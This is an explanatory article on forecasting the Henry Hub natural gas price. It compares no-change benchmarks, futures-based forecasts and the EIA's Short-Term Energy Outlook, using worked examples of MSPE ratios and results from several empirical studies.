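# Forecasting the Henry Hub natural gas price: which methods have beaten the random walk

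## The Henry Hub price and how a forecast of it is scored

Henry Hub is a pipeline junction near Erath, Louisiana, and the price of natural gas delivered there is the North American benchmark. S&P Global's *Our Price Explained* lists ten pipelines that meet at the hub, connected by a system that Sabine Pipe Line operates. Shippers can reach markets across the United States from the hub, so local markets tend to price their gas as a differential to Henry Hub. This differential reflects transport costs, free pipeline capacity and regional conditions, according to CME Group's *Understanding Henry Hub*. It can be large. On November 4, 2026, gas at the hub averaged $2.61 per million British thermal units (MMBtu, the energy in roughly 1,000 cubic feet), while gas for New York City sold for $1.03 after weeks of mild weather, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Too Much Gas, Too Little Cold* (2026).

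The hub owes much of its standing to the futures market. In the early 1990s it became the official delivery point for the New York Mercantile Exchange's gas futures. Braziel recounts in *Henry the Hub, I Am I Am* that another area had looked certain to win that role until a team from Sabine, then part of Texaco, secured it for Henry Hub.

Utilities, gas producers and regulators all need forecasts of this price, and the simplest forecast is that it will stay where it is. That would be the best possible forecast if the price were a random walk, a series whose changes nobody can predict from what came before. The fullest test of whether any method does better is *Forecasting Natural Gas Prices in Real Time* (Baumeister, Huber and colleagues, 2025), which compares some 60 methods over 27 years.

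### How the price forms, and why it spikes

Traders strike deals for gas to flow the next day, and trade publishers turn the reported deals into a daily index for each location. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) takes the daily prices in its *Natural Gas Weekly Update* (2025) from an index published by Natural Gas Intelligence. Baumeister and colleagues note that about 99% of gas sales in the United States use spot prices of this kind. In Europe, only 15% of wholesale purchases did as late as 2005, because long-term contracts tied the price of most gas to the price of oil.

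Neither buyers nor sellers of gas can adjust much in the short run. Households heat their homes whatever gas costs that week, and producers cannot drill a new well in time for a cold snap. Severe cold also freezes existing wells, so supply falls just as demand peaks. Stored gas covers part of the gap, and the price has to rise until some large user, such as a utility that can switch to idle coal plants, burns less gas and closes the rest.

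The sharpest recent price spike came in January 2026. The daily price reached nearly $8.15 on January 22, according to EIA's *Severe winter weather across large portions of the country* (2026). The next day, as Winter Storm Fern arrived, it set a nominal record of $30.72. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) gives a monthly average of $7.72, up 81% from December, and reports that US gas production fell by 3% while utilities made the largest weekly withdrawal from storage on record. Futures traders correctly expected the shortage to be short-lived, and the monthly average fell to $3.62 in February and $2.77 by April.

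Earlier spikes ended the same way, though more slowly. In the twelve months after each peak, the monthly price in EIA's *Henry Hub Natural Gas Spot Price* fell from $8.90 (December 2000) to $2.30, from $13.42 (October 2005) to $5.85, from $12.69 (June 2008) to $3.80, and from $8.81 (August 2022) to $2.58. The pattern makes economic sense, because weather passes, damaged wells return to production, and high prices encourage drilling and lead power plants to switch to coal. But any list of peaks chosen in hindsight will show falls. In September 2000 the price was $5.06, twice that of a year earlier, and a forecaster who expected a quick decline would have been badly wrong, since the peak was still three months away. Only a test on forecasts made without hindsight can show whether prices fall back regularly enough for the tendency to be useful in forecasting.

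Seasonal demand is also an unreliable guide to the price. Demand is highest in winter because of heating, with a smaller peak in summer, when power stations burn more gas to meet the demand for air conditioning. Yet in EIA's figures, gas cost more in December than in September in only 17 of the 29 years from 1997 to 2025, partly because companies store gas in summer to sell in winter, which evens out the price. Extreme weather doesn't always raise the price either. The average for June to August 2026 was $2.93, 6% lower than the previous summer, despite exceptional heat, according to Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat* (2026).

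### Daily and monthly, nominal and real

"The Henry Hub price" can mean several numbers, including the daily price and the monthly average. In the week of November 13 to 19, 2025, the daily price moved between $3.49 and $3.93, and the average for November was $3.79. Most published forecasts are for the monthly average, which matters to a power company that buys gas every day, while a trader who must close a position on a given date cares about the daily price.

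Both are nominal prices, the dollars actually paid. Economists often prefer the real price, which is the nominal price divided by an index of consumer prices. The choice affects what "no change" means, because a constant real price implies a nominal price that rises with inflation. At 2.5% inflation, a no-change forecast of the real price made when gas is at $3.00 implies a nominal price of about $3.15 two years later. That 15-cent difference is small compared with the swings just described.

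### Errors, ratios and significance

The no-change forecast sets the price in every future month equal to the latest price, which is the most recent monthly average unless stated otherwise. To compare another method with it fairly, researchers make out-of-sample forecasts, fitting the model only to data from before the month being forecast. Almost any model with enough coefficients can fit the past well, but such models often forecast poorly.

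The usual score is the mean squared prediction error (MSPE), the average of the squared differences between each forecast and the price that followed. The MSPE ratio is a method's MSPE divided by that of the no-change forecast, so a ratio below 1 means the method was more accurate.

Suppose that a method produced three forecasts, each for six months ahead. All the prices here are invented, in dollars per MMBtu.

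| Latest price (the no-change forecast) | Method's forecast | Price six months later | No-change error | Method's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 2.80 | 3.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3.40 | 3.30 | 3.00 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The squared no-change errors are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.25, which sum to 0.50. The method's are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which sum to 0.38. Both sums cover three forecasts, so the MSPE ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76, meaning the method's MSPE is 24% lower than that of the no-change forecast.

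Some studies report the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is in dollars rather than squared dollars. The RMSE ratio is the square root of the MSPE ratio, and the square root of 0.76 is 0.87. The same three forecasts can therefore show a 24% gain in a paper that reports MSPE and a 13% gain in one that reports RMSE. Readers have to convert one measure into the other before comparing such studies.

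Squaring also gives price spikes so much weight that a few months can decide a comparison covering decades. A miss of $4.00 counts as much as a hundred misses of 40 cents. At a one-month horizon, the no-change forecast would have made two large errors around the January 2026 spike, missing by $3.46 when the price rose and by $4.10 when it fell.

For that reason researchers check whether a ratio below 1 could be luck, usually with the test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. A Reserve Bank of Australia study of currencies, *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), sets out the steps. Researchers subtract the benchmark's squared error from the method's for each month, then check whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would allow, given how much the differences vary. In the invented example the differences are 0.16, −0.07 and −0.21.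 Their average of −0.04 favors the method, but its ordinary standard error is about 0.11, so the result could easily be luck. Real applications also need a correction, because two twelve-month forecasts made a month apart share eleven months of news and tend to miss in the same direction. The Australian study uses standard errors that allow for this overlap.

The success ratio, a cruder score, is the share of forecasts that got the direction of the price change right. It does not measure the size of the errors, so a method can have a high success ratio and still have a poor MSPE.

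### The design of the Baumeister study

Baumeister and colleagues scored forecasts of the monthly average of the real Henry Hub price, one to 24 months ahead. One of the four authors, Thomas Lee, works at EIA, which produced some of those forecasts.

Henry Hub prices do not go back far enough to estimate a model, so they joined the average wellhead price from January 1976 to October 1993, a Henry Hub price from the *Wall Street Journal* up to the end of 1996, and EIA's spot price from January 1997. They then made forecasts as if they were in January 1997, estimating each model on data from 1976 onward and forecasting the next two years. Each month for 27 years, they added one observation, estimated every model again and made new forecasts. They scored the forecasts for February 1997 to February 2024.

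The study takes more care than most to use the data a forecaster would have had at the time. Agencies publish figures on gas production or storage late and then revise them. A researcher who uses today's version to test forecasts for 2005 is using numbers that did not exist in 2005, and the results will look too good. The team therefore rebuilt the data month by month as first published, much of it by hand from old issues of EIA's *Monthly Energy Review*. The official weather indexes had no such archive, so the team assumed that nobody had revised them.

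Late publication leaves holes at the end of each month's data: production figures, for example, lack between one and three of the latest months. The authors filled the holes with simple rules:

- For production, they assumed the same growth over the year before as in the latest known month.
- For gas in storage, they repeated the monthly change of a year earlier.
- For consumption, they took the figure for the same month of the previous year.
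- For temperature measures, they used the average for that calendar month over the last ten years.
- For consumer prices, which come out a month late, they applied the past average rate of inflation.

They scored every forecast against the real price in the May 2024 data and divided each method's mean squared prediction error (MSPE) by that of the monthly no-change forecast. They report Diebold-Mariano test results for the futures, EIA and last-day forecasts and for one simple smoothing method, but not for the models with estimated coefficients. A ratio of 0.85 for one of those models therefore has no significance test of its own. An appendix repeats the exercise for the nominal price.

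### The last day of the month or the whole month

A forecaster who assumes "no change" at the end of January still has to choose a starting price, such as the January average or the price on the last trading day. At short horizons, this choice can determine whether a method beats the no-change forecast.

Reinhard Ellwanger and Stephen Snudden argued in 2023, in work on oil, for using the last day's price as the benchmark. If the daily price is a random walk, the latest daily price is the best forecast of every later day's price, and so of their average. The monthly average is out of date because it includes prices from three and four weeks ago. A method can therefore beat it just by using more recent prices, without any insight into the market. An earlier Bank of Canada paper, *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (2020), applied the stricter last-day test to the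 standard oil models. Only forecasts from futures prices were significantly better than that benchmark, and only beyond six months.

The size of the effect can be calculated by assuming that the daily price is a random walk and that a month contains many trading days. Take the variance of one month's worth of daily price changes as the unit. When the last day's price is used to forecast the average price *h* months ahead, the error has a variance of *h* − 2/3. Using the monthly average instead raises the variance by a third, to *h* − 1/3, because the average includes older prices. The expected MSPE ratio is therefore (*h* − 2/3)/(*h* − 1/3). At one month it is one half, a 50% reduction, which is close to the largest theoretical gain of 45% in the Bank of Canada paper. The extra third does not grow with the horizon, so it matters less at longer horizons.

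The table lists these theoretical values next to the ratios that Baumeister and colleagues found for gas. All values are for the last-day forecast relative to the monthly average.

| Horizon (months) | If daily prices were a random walk | Gas, February 1997 to February 2024 | Gas, September 2005 to February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.671 | 0.439 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.976 | 0.852 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 1.051 | 1.044 |
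| 9 | 0.96 | 1.046 | 1.040 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 1.051 | 1.065 |
| 18 | 0.98 | 1.072 | 1.073 |
| 24 | 0.99 | 1.076 | 1.050 |

At one month, using the last daily price as the forecast cuts the squared error by a third, and no single method in the study is more accurate. At three months, the advantage has almost disappeared. From six months on, the last-day forecast is the worse of the two, by 4 to 8%.

That last result probably arises because the daily gas price is not a random walk. Part of any one day's price is a disturbance that soon disappears, and averaging over a month dilutes it. Staleness cannot explain the result, because it would bring the ratio up toward 1 but never past it. A forecaster who started from the price on January 23, 2026, would have predicted $30.72 for every month of the following two years. Short-lived disturbances can also help the last-day forecast at one month, when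 a spike is over before the month ends. A freeze in the middle of February 2021 pushed that month's average to $5.35, and March averaged $2.62. A forecast based on the February average carried the spike into March, although the daily price had already fallen back.

Daily exchange rates come much closer to a random walk than daily gas prices do. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* reports that in almost all of the 83 countries it covers, the end-of-month rate was a better no-change forecast of the monthly average than the latest monthly average was. For ordinary two-currency rates, models that used daily data nearly always beat the monthly-average benchmark but hardly ever beat the end-of-month one, so their apparent success came from the weakness of the monthly-average benchmark.

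The right benchmark for gas therefore depends on the horizon. At horizons of six months or more, the monthly average is the conventional choice and the harder one to beat, and gains over it do not come from using more recent prices. At one month, it is far too easy to beat. Dividing a method's one-month ratio by 0.671 corrects for this, provided that the ratio covers the same years. For example, a method with a ratio of 0.90 had about 34% more squared error than a forecast that simply used the last daily price.

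Snudden's *Seize the Last Day* proposes estimating models on end-of-period prices even when the target is an average, and finds large gains over models estimated on averages. For oil, Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2026) have since shown that models with daily price information can outperform even the last-day benchmark at short horizons, which no earlier model had done. Baumeister and colleagues estimated their gas models on monthly averages, so their one-month-ahead results probably understate how accurate such models could be.

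### The same month last year

Another forecast that needs no model is that next January's price will equal last January's. Comparing a method with this forecast tests whether the method captures anything beyond seasonal patterns. A model's July forecast of the January price might beat the no-change forecast only because the model accounts for January being cold. That explanation becomes less plausible if the model also beats the forecast based on last January's price.

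At horizons of three, six, nine or 18 months, a gain over the no-change forecast could come from a fixed seasonal pattern. It cannot at exactly 12 or 24 months, because the no-change forecast then starts from the same calendar month as its target.

Baumeister and colleagues' main results don't include a forecast that uses the price from the same month a year earlier, although they use that rule to fill gaps in gas consumption data. EIA's monthly prices allow a rough check for January. Over the 29 Januaries from 1998 to 2026, using the previous January's price as the forecast gave a mean squared error about 11% larger than using the previous July's. Much of the year-old price's forecast error came from January 2002, when the forecast was $8.17 because prices had spiked the winter before, but gas averaged $2.32.

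## Futures prices as forecasts

A natural gas futures contract fixes a price today for gas that the seller will deliver at Henry Hub in a particular later month. Contracts trade for every month up to more than 12 years ahead, so anyone can look up the current price of gas for delivery next January. Farag notes in *Essays in Empirical Analysis of Energy Markets* (2024) that the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank both use futures prices in their commodity forecasts. This assumes that a futures price is close to the price traders expect, and the costs of storage and risk both affect whether it is.

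### How storage links futures and spot prices

A company that can store gas can sell it now or later, and this choice links the spot price to the futures price. *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of Commodity Futures Prices* (Reeve and Vigfusson, 2011) derives the link by assuming that no trade can earn a guaranteed profit.

Suppose gas costs $3.00 in July and the contract for January delivery trades at $3.80. Storing the gas underground for six months costs 30 cents, and financing it costs 6 cents in interest. A company with storage space can buy gas now, sell the January contract and deliver the gas in January. It spends $3.36 and receives $3.80, so it earns 44 cents whatever happens to the market. As other companies do the same, their buying raises the July price and their selling lowers the January price, until the gap shrinks to the 36 cents that storage and interest cost.

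If the January contract instead trades at $2.50, a company with gas in storage could sell it now for $3.00, avoid the 36 cents in costs and buy it back in January for $2.50, a gain of 86 cents. If companies keep their gas anyway, having it on hand must be worth at least that much to them. Economists call this value the convenience yield. It is highest when stocks are low, and it exists because a utility that runs short in a cold snap has to pay the market price, however high, or cut customers off.

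Together the two cases give

F = S × (1 + R + C − Y)

where F is the futures price and S the spot price. R, C and Y are the interest, the storage cost and the convenience yield up to the delivery date, each as a share of the spot price. In the first example Y is zero, and F comes to 3.00 × (1 + 0.02 + 0.10) = $3.36. In the second, a futures price of $2.50 implies a Y of about 0.29.

When stocks are ample, futures prices tend to be above the spot price, which traders call contango. When gas is scarce now, they tend to be below it, which is called backwardation. Traders limit contango by storing gas and selling it forward, as long as they can rent space, which becomes expensive as the caverns fill up. Nothing similar limits backwardation, because traders can't move gas from a later month to an earlier one.

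When the futures curve is flat, the futures forecast and the no-change forecast are nearly the same, so neither can beat the other by much. Traders may still have a view about the future when the curve is flat. If they come to expect a tight winter, they store more gas in July, and the July price rises along with the January one. Flat curves are normal for metals, which are easy to store. According to Reeve and Vigfusson, from 1990 to 2010 the futures price of nickel for delivery in 15 months was within 5% of the spot price 73% of the time. For gas, which is difficult and dangerous to store, the year-ahead price was that close only 24% of the time, and it was more than 15% above the spot price 28% of the time. Gas futures can therefore beat the no-change forecast, or lose to it, by more than most other commodity futures can.

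### How a risk premium biases the forecast

Traders may also accept a futures price that differs from the price they expect. Suppose everyone expects gas to cost $3.50 in January. A producer with loans to repay may prefer a guaranteed $3.40, and a speculator who buys the contract at that price earns 10 cents on average for taking the risk. The futures price is then 10 cents too low as a forecast. If utilities are more eager to lock in a price than producers are, the futures price rises above $3.50, and speculators who sell contracts earn the difference on average.

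Which side pays the premium depends on who wants the insurance more. Reeve and Vigfusson looked at the combined futures positions of commodity producers and users. In most markets the group had sold more contracts than it had bought, which suggests futures prices below the expected spot price. In the energy markets the group was much closer to balance, so theory gives little guidance on the direction of any premium in gas.

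A small, constant premium hardly affects accuracy. A bias of 10 cents adds 0.01 to the MSPE, while a single miss of $1.00 adds 1.00 to the sum of squared errors before averaging. A varying premium reduces accuracy more, because a forecaster will mistake its movements for information about the future price.

### What a slope of 1 means

The usual test for bias is a regression of the later price change on the basis, the gap between the futures price and the current price:

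later price change = α + β × basis + error

Both changes are in percent or logarithms. If α is 0 and the slope β is 1, futures prices are unbiased. When a contract trades 10% above the current price, the price then rises by 10% on average. If the slope is 0, the basis does not help predict the change in price. If it is 0.5, the price moves on average half as far as the futures price implied. A slope other than 1 can come from a risk premium or from mistaken expectations, and the regression does not distinguish between them.

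Chinn and Coibion (2014), in *The Predictive Content of Commodity Futures*, ran this regression on month-end prices for 14 commodities. Their gas data run from April 1990 to July 2012. They used the nearest futures contract as the current price, so their "three-month" horizon covers a two-month change and their "12-month" horizon covers an 11-month change. The slopes for gas were 1.02 at three months, 0.77 at six months and 0.74 at 12 months. All three were clearly above zero, and only the six-month slope differed significantly from 1.

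Other samples give similar slopes. Reeve and Vigfusson estimated a slope of 0.85 at one year for 1990 to 2010. Haag, Hottman and Tinkham found slopes of 0.94 at three months, 0.89 at six months and 0.86 at 12 months in data from 2005 onward (*Revisiting the Forecasting Potential of Futures Prices*, Federal Reserve note, 2026).

Unbiased forecasts can still be inaccurate. Chinn and Coibion found that the basis explained 24% of the variation in gas price changes at a three-month horizon, 19% at six months and 10% at 12 months. Those figures are high for a commodity (for oil they were 3%, 6% and 7%), but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

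Biased forecasts can also beat the no-change forecast. If *y* is the price change and *x* is the basis, the no-change forecast has a squared error of *y*², and the futures forecast has a squared error of (*y* − *x*)², or *y*² − 2*xy* + *x*². The futures forecast therefore has the smaller average error if 2*xy* is larger than *x*² on average. With an intercept of zero, this is true exactly when the slope is above one half, and a slope of 0.74 is well above that.

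The same algebra turns the regression results into accuracy scores. If average changes are small enough to ignore and the slope is near 1, futures reduce the MSPE by about the share of variation explained. Chinn and Coibion's three-month result therefore implies an MSPE ratio of 0.76 and an RMSE ratio of 0.87, compared with the 0.88 they report. For six and 12 months, the calculation gives RMSE ratios of 0.91 and 0.96, and they report 0.92 and 0.96. Their regressions and accuracy scores reflect the same facts, so they are not separate evidence for futures.

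### Attempts to correct the bias

If futures prices are biased, a forecaster could estimate α and β and adjust for them. Reeve and Vigfusson tried this using only data available at the time, re-estimating both over a moving 30-month window. The adjustment made the forecasts worse. Over their full sample, unadjusted gas futures had an MSPE 22% lower than the adjusted forecasts at three months and 18% lower at a year. The only exception among all their commodities was the three-month gas forecast from 2003 to 2010, which the adjustment improved by about 2%. Farag likewise found that simple futures forecasts consistently outperformed versions with estimated coefficients.

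The adjustment fails because estimates of the bias in gas futures keep changing, and formal tests for it give a different result in almost every sample. Chinn, LeBlanc and Coibion (2005), in *The Predictive Content of Energy Futures*, judged futures unbiased for four energy products, except for gas at the three-month horizon. Chinn and Coibion (2014) rejected a slope of 1, which unbiasedness requires, for gas at six months but not at three. Haag and colleagues rejected unbiasedness at three and six months but not at 12.

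The estimated slope also depends on the method of estimation. When Chinn and Coibion allowed for alternating calm and turbulent periods in the market, their 12-month slope for gas fell from 0.74 to 0.43, below the one-half threshold. That method gives less weight to turbulent months, so the long-dated gas contract may have been most informative when the market was turbulent.

### From a futures price to a forecast of the real price

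Baumeister and colleagues forecast the real price, so they had to remove expected inflation from the futures price. Their formula is

forecast = R × (1 + f − s − π)

where R is this month's average real price, f is the logarithm of the futures price for delivery *h* months ahead, s is the logarithm of the spot price, and π is expected inflation over the *h* months. They set π from average inflation over the previous ten years.

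Suppose gas averages $3.00 this month, the contract for delivery in 12 months trades at $3.60, and expected inflation is 2.5%. R is $3.00 in today's dollars. The log difference between the futures price and the current price is ln(3.60 ÷ 3.00) = 0.182. The futures-based forecast is 3.00 × (1 + 0.182 − 0.025) = $3.47 in today's dollars, compared with $3.00 for the no-change forecast.

Dividing $3.60 by 1.025 would give $3.51, so the formula is an approximation. It always errs on the low side, and the error is small when the gap between the spot and futures prices is small but becomes serious as the gap widens. With gas at $8.00 during a spike and the 12-month contract at $4.00, dividing by 1.025 gives a forecast of $3.90, while the formula gives $2.25. Gas prices have sometimes fallen that far after a spike, so the approximation may have made futures look like somewhat better forecasts than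 they were.

### Accuracy from one month to two years

The table gives the MSPE ratios that Baumeister and colleagues found for futures, relative to the no-change forecast based on the latest monthly average. An asterisk marks gains that are statistically significant at the 10% level.

| Horizon (months) | February 1997 to February 2024 | September 2005 to February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.897* | 0.891* |
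| 3 | 0.978 | 1.068 |
| 6 | 0.848* | 0.941 |
| 9 | 0.792* | 0.849 |
| 12 | 0.758* | 0.802* |
| 15 | 0.811* | 0.849 |
| 18 | 0.838* | 0.851 |
| 21 | 0.859 | 0.813 |
| 24 | 0.892 | 0.799 |

Over the full 27 years, futures beat the no-change forecast at every horizon, and by the most a year ahead, when their MSPE was 24% lower. They ranked first at nine months, and the statistical test could not rule them out as the best single method at any horizon, although it could rule out almost none of the 60 methods at horizons as short as nine months.

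The gain at one month is misleading. A forecast that repeated the last daily price had a ratio of 0.671 over the same years, and futures had a third more squared error than that. This is probably because the team averaged daily futures prices over the month, which made them as out of date as the monthly average spot price. At three months, futures had a ratio of 0.978 and the last daily price had a ratio of 0.976. This objection does not apply to the gains from six months on.

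When the sample starts in 2005, the gain from futures over the no-change forecast falls from 15% to 6% at six months but rises from 11% to 20% at 24 months. At three months, futures do worse than the no-change forecast. Only the one-month and 12-month gains are statistically significant in this shorter sample, partly because it contains only about nine separate two-year spans and so provides little independent evidence at long horizons. Over the same years, EIA's published forecasts were more accurate than futures at horizons of six to 12 months.

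Two earlier studies used month-end futures prices and nominal prices. For gas, Chinn and Coibion found RMSE ratios of 0.88, 0.92 and 0.96 at three, six and 12 months for 1990 to 2012, but 0.95, 0.99 and 1.01 for 2003 to 2012. Reeve and Vigfusson reported MSPE ratios, so the table shows MSPE ratios for both studies.

| Study | Years | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinn and Coibion | 1990–2012 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
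| Chinn and Coibion | 2003–2012 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Reeve and Vigfusson | 1990–2010 | 0.88 | – | 0.86 |
| Reeve and Vigfusson | 2003–2010 | 0.92 | – | 0.94 |

Three of these results are statistically significant: Chinn and Coibion's three-month figure for the full period and both of Reeve and Vigfusson's figures for 1990 to 2010. Neither study found a significant gain from 2003 onward. In those years, futures still did better than the statistical models of past prices that Chinn and Coibion tried, which did worse than the no-change forecast at all three horizons.

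Futures also helped predict direction. Chinn and Coibion tested how often a rise or fall in the gas basis correctly signaled that the next price change would be higher or lower than the one before. The signal was correct 68% of the time at three months and 73% at six and 12 months, compared with about half the time for guessing.

The result least favorable to futures comes from daily data. *Are natural gas spot and futures prices predictable?* (Mishra and Smyth, 2016) found that Henry Hub futures predicted the size of later spot prices no better than a random walk did. It also found that spot and futures prices were partly predictable from their own past, once the tests allowed for changing volatility and two breaks in the series. In a simulation, trading against recent price moves was profitable under some conditions. The failure of futures to beat the random walk therefore doesn't show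 that the price follows one.

### Whether the slope of the curve matters

A futures price close to the spot price adds little to the no-change forecast. Reeve and Vigfusson found that, on average across 15 commodities, futures improved on that forecast most when the two prices were far apart. Reichsfeld and Roache (2011) found no such pattern in *Do Commodity Futures Help Forecast Spot Prices?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper on ten commodities. In these tests, futures were hard to beat at horizons of up to two years, but their accuracy did not depend on the slope of the futures curve or on whether prices were rising or falling.

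For gas, the direction of the futures curve's slope matters as well as its steepness. The next table shows year-ahead results from Reeve and Vigfusson for 1990 to 2010 and from Haag and colleagues for 2005 to July 2025. Haag and colleagues reported RMSE ratios and left out months when the spot and futures prices were within 5% of each other.

| Year-ahead futures price relative to current price | 1990–2010, MSPE ratio | 2005–2025, RMSE ratio | 2005–2025, as MSPE ratio |
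|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15% below | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 5 to 15% below | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Within 5% | 1.01 | – | – |
| 5 to 15% above | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| More than 15% above | 0.76 | 1.16 | 1.35 |

In both periods, futures roughly halved the squared error in steep backwardation, when gas for delivery in a year was much cheaper than gas now. In steep contango, they reduced the error by a quarter in the earlier period but increased it by a third in the later one. In the later period, this asymmetry was milder at shorter horizons. The RMSE ratios in steep backwardation were 0.60 at three months and 0.64 at six, compared with 0.96 and 0.93 in steep contango.

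This asymmetry could partly explain the disagreement about slopes. A test that treats steep backwardation and steep contango alike would combine the gains in backwardation with the losses in contango, and might find no effect for a commodity like gas. Results also differ by commodity. Year-ahead oil futures did well in steep contango in both studies, while wheat futures were less accurate than the no-change forecast in most of the three-month and six-month comparisons in the Federal Reserve note.

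In the year-ahead regressions for gas, the slopes in the two samples are almost identical, at 0.85 and 0.86, but the intercept is 0.01 in the earlier sample and −0.08 in the later one. When the futures price was 20% above the current price, the earlier estimates imply that the price then rose by about 18%, close to the futures forecast. The later estimates imply a rise of 9%, which made the no-change forecast slightly more accurate than futures. With futures 10% above the current price, the later estimates imply almost no rise. With futures 20% below, they imply a fall of 25%, which made futures far more accurate than the no-change forecast.

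In the later period, the gas price kept ending up lower than futures had implied, whichever way the curve sloped. The shale boom is the obvious explanation. Output from fracking grew steeply from about 2006, and traders who kept underestimating it would have kept paying too much for future gas. A risk premium would produce the same pattern if utilities paid extra for a guaranteed price. Which explanation is right matters to anyone using futures today, because a premium might persist, while there is no reason to expect traders to underestimate supply forever. The data cannot settle the question, since at 12 months Haag and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that gas futures were unbiased.

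Much of the success of futures in backwardation comes from price spikes fading. Haag and colleagues compared futures with a rule that reverses part of the past year's price change. For gas, the rule multiplies the current price by the past year's price ratio raised to the power −0.29. If gas has doubled from $3.00 to $6.00, the forecast is 6.00 × 2^(−0.29), or about $4.91. In steep backwardation, the year-ahead RMSE ratio of futures to this rule was 0.88, compared with 0.70 against the no-change forecast. In mild backwardation it was 1.01, so futures had no advantage over the rule. The comparison slightly favors the rule, because they estimated the −0.29 from the whole sample, including prices from after the forecast dates.

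There are also fewer independent cases than the number of months suggests. Gas was in steep backwardation 12% of the time in Reeve and Vigfusson's data, or about 30 months in 21 years, and those months tend to cluster around a few price spikes. Neither study reports significance tests for the separate groups.

### Why the studies disagree

In *Can Futures Prices Predict the Real Price of Primary Commodities?*, Farag, Snudden and Upton (2024) forecast the average monthly price of 17 commodities. They traced the mixed results of earlier work on futures to differences in how researchers had sampled futures prices, which no-change forecast they had used as a benchmark, and which years they had studied. For most of the commodities, futures beat a no-change forecast based on the price on the last day of the month, and they worked best when the futures price was also taken from that day.

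Averaging futures prices over a month can make a forecast worse because the average includes old information. It can also mix contracts for different delivery months, because the nearest contract expires partway through the month. Mixing contracts is a small problem for gas. Trading in the February contract stops on the third-last business day of January, so a January average of the nearest contract refers almost entirely to February gas. The old information is still a problem, and it matters most for forecasts one month ahead.

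Differences in how the studies sampled futures prices cannot explain the largest gap in their results, at 12 months. Baumeister and colleagues found a 20% reduction in the MSPE since 2005 despite averaging their futures prices, while Chinn and Coibion used up-to-date month-end prices and found no gain for 2003 to 2012. The measure of the current price is a more likely cause. Baumeister and colleagues started from the average spot price, which includes any spike in full. Chinn and Coibion and the Federal Reserve note started from the nearest futures contract, which covers a whole month of gas still to be delivered. During a freeze, this contract rises much less than the spot price because traders already know that the weather will pass. The average spot price fell by more than half in the month after the January 2026 spike. In a study based on spot prices, futures forecasts would have received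 credit for much of that fall. Most of it would have been absent from a study that started from the nearest contract at the end of January.

Mishra and Smyth found no advantage for futures in daily spot data, although by the same reasoning futures should do well there, because daily data show the sharpest spikes. However, nobody can foresee the disturbance on the exact day being forecast, and that noise adds to the errors of every method and pulls the ratio toward 1. Their result fits best with the monthly studies at horizons of up to about three months, where Baumeister and colleagues also found little gain beyond what the latest daily price offers.

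Seasonality accounts for part of the gain at short horizons. A January contract bought in October costs more partly because January is cold, which is predictable from the calendar alone. When Chinn and Coibion removed the regular seasonal pattern from gas futures, the share of price changes that the basis explained at three months fell from 24% to 14%. But seasonality cannot produce a gain at 12 months, the horizon at which futures did best in the results of Baumeister and colleagues.

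At every horizon, the results depend on the years chosen. In Chinn and Coibion's five-year windows, the average RMSE ratio for energy futures rose from about 0.90 in the 1990s to almost 0.98 by 2012. Baumeister and colleagues also found that gas futures did well early on at three months but had lost nearly all of their advantage by 2010. Thin trading does not convincingly explain the decline, since Chinn and Coibion found that it accounted for only a tenth of the differences in bias between contracts and had no detectable effect on forecast errors.

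There was no such steady decline at longer horizons, since the 24-month forecasts of Baumeister and colleagues did better after 2005 than over the full period. But Farag found that gas futures became less accurate again in the last two years of his data, especially at long horizons.

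## The record of the US government's published forecasts

EIA publishes a free monthly forecast of the Henry Hub price in the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (STEO). Since 2005, these forecasts have been much more accurate than the no-change forecast at horizons of nine and 12 months, but much less accurate at one month.

### How EIA makes the forecast

EIA's *Natural Gas Consumption and Prices* (2015) is the fullest public description of the method. It documents the gas part of the STEO model as it stood that year. The whole model had more than 2,000 equations, about 450 of which EIA had estimated from past data.

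EIA starts with employment and industrial production figures from a commercial model of the US economy, and forecasts of heating degree days from the national weather agency. Heating degree days measure how far and for how long temperatures stay below the level at which people turn on the heating. The weather forecasts run up to 14 months ahead, and beyond that EIA assumes the average of a past 20-year period.

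Other equations use these assumptions to calculate gas consumption. Households burn an extra 0.86 billion cubic feet per day (Bcf/d) for each degree that the average day is colder than normal. January 2014 averaged 3.8 degrees colder than normal, which added about 3.3 Bcf/d, or a quarter of average household use. Separate equations calculate the monthly change in each region's stored gas from the season, the weather and how far stocks already are from their average over the previous seven years.

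The equation for the Henry Hub price is short:

log(price) = constant + 0.66 × log(last month's price) − 0.05 × storage gap + 0.043 × extra heating degree days + 0.046 × extra cooling degree days + seasonal terms

The storage gap is the log difference between current stocks and their average for the same month in recent years. The degree days are daily averages relative to normal. EIA estimated the equation on the 72 months from 2009 to 2014, with adjustments for a few unusual months.

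With a coefficient of 0.66, the forecast returns quickly to a normal level, which is about $3.60 when weather and stocks are average. If gas costs $6.00 now, the equation gives about $5.05 next month, $4.18 in three months and $3.76 in six, leaving seasonal terms aside. Storage has surprisingly little effect. Stocks 10% below average raise the next month's price by only about half a percent, and the storage coefficient is not statistically different from zero.

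EIA tested the equation by estimating it on data up to 2012 and forecasting the next two years. The forecasts averaged $3.71 for 2013 and $4.50 for 2014, and actual prices averaged $3.73 and $4.39. But the test used the actual weather and storage figures for those years, which no forecaster would have had. It therefore shows how well the equation explains prices when those figures are known, which is much easier than forecasting prices without them.

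According to the documentation, the Henry Hub price in the STEO is "generally determined by analyst judgment", so analysts can account for events the equation leaves out, such as a damaged export terminal or a new pipeline.

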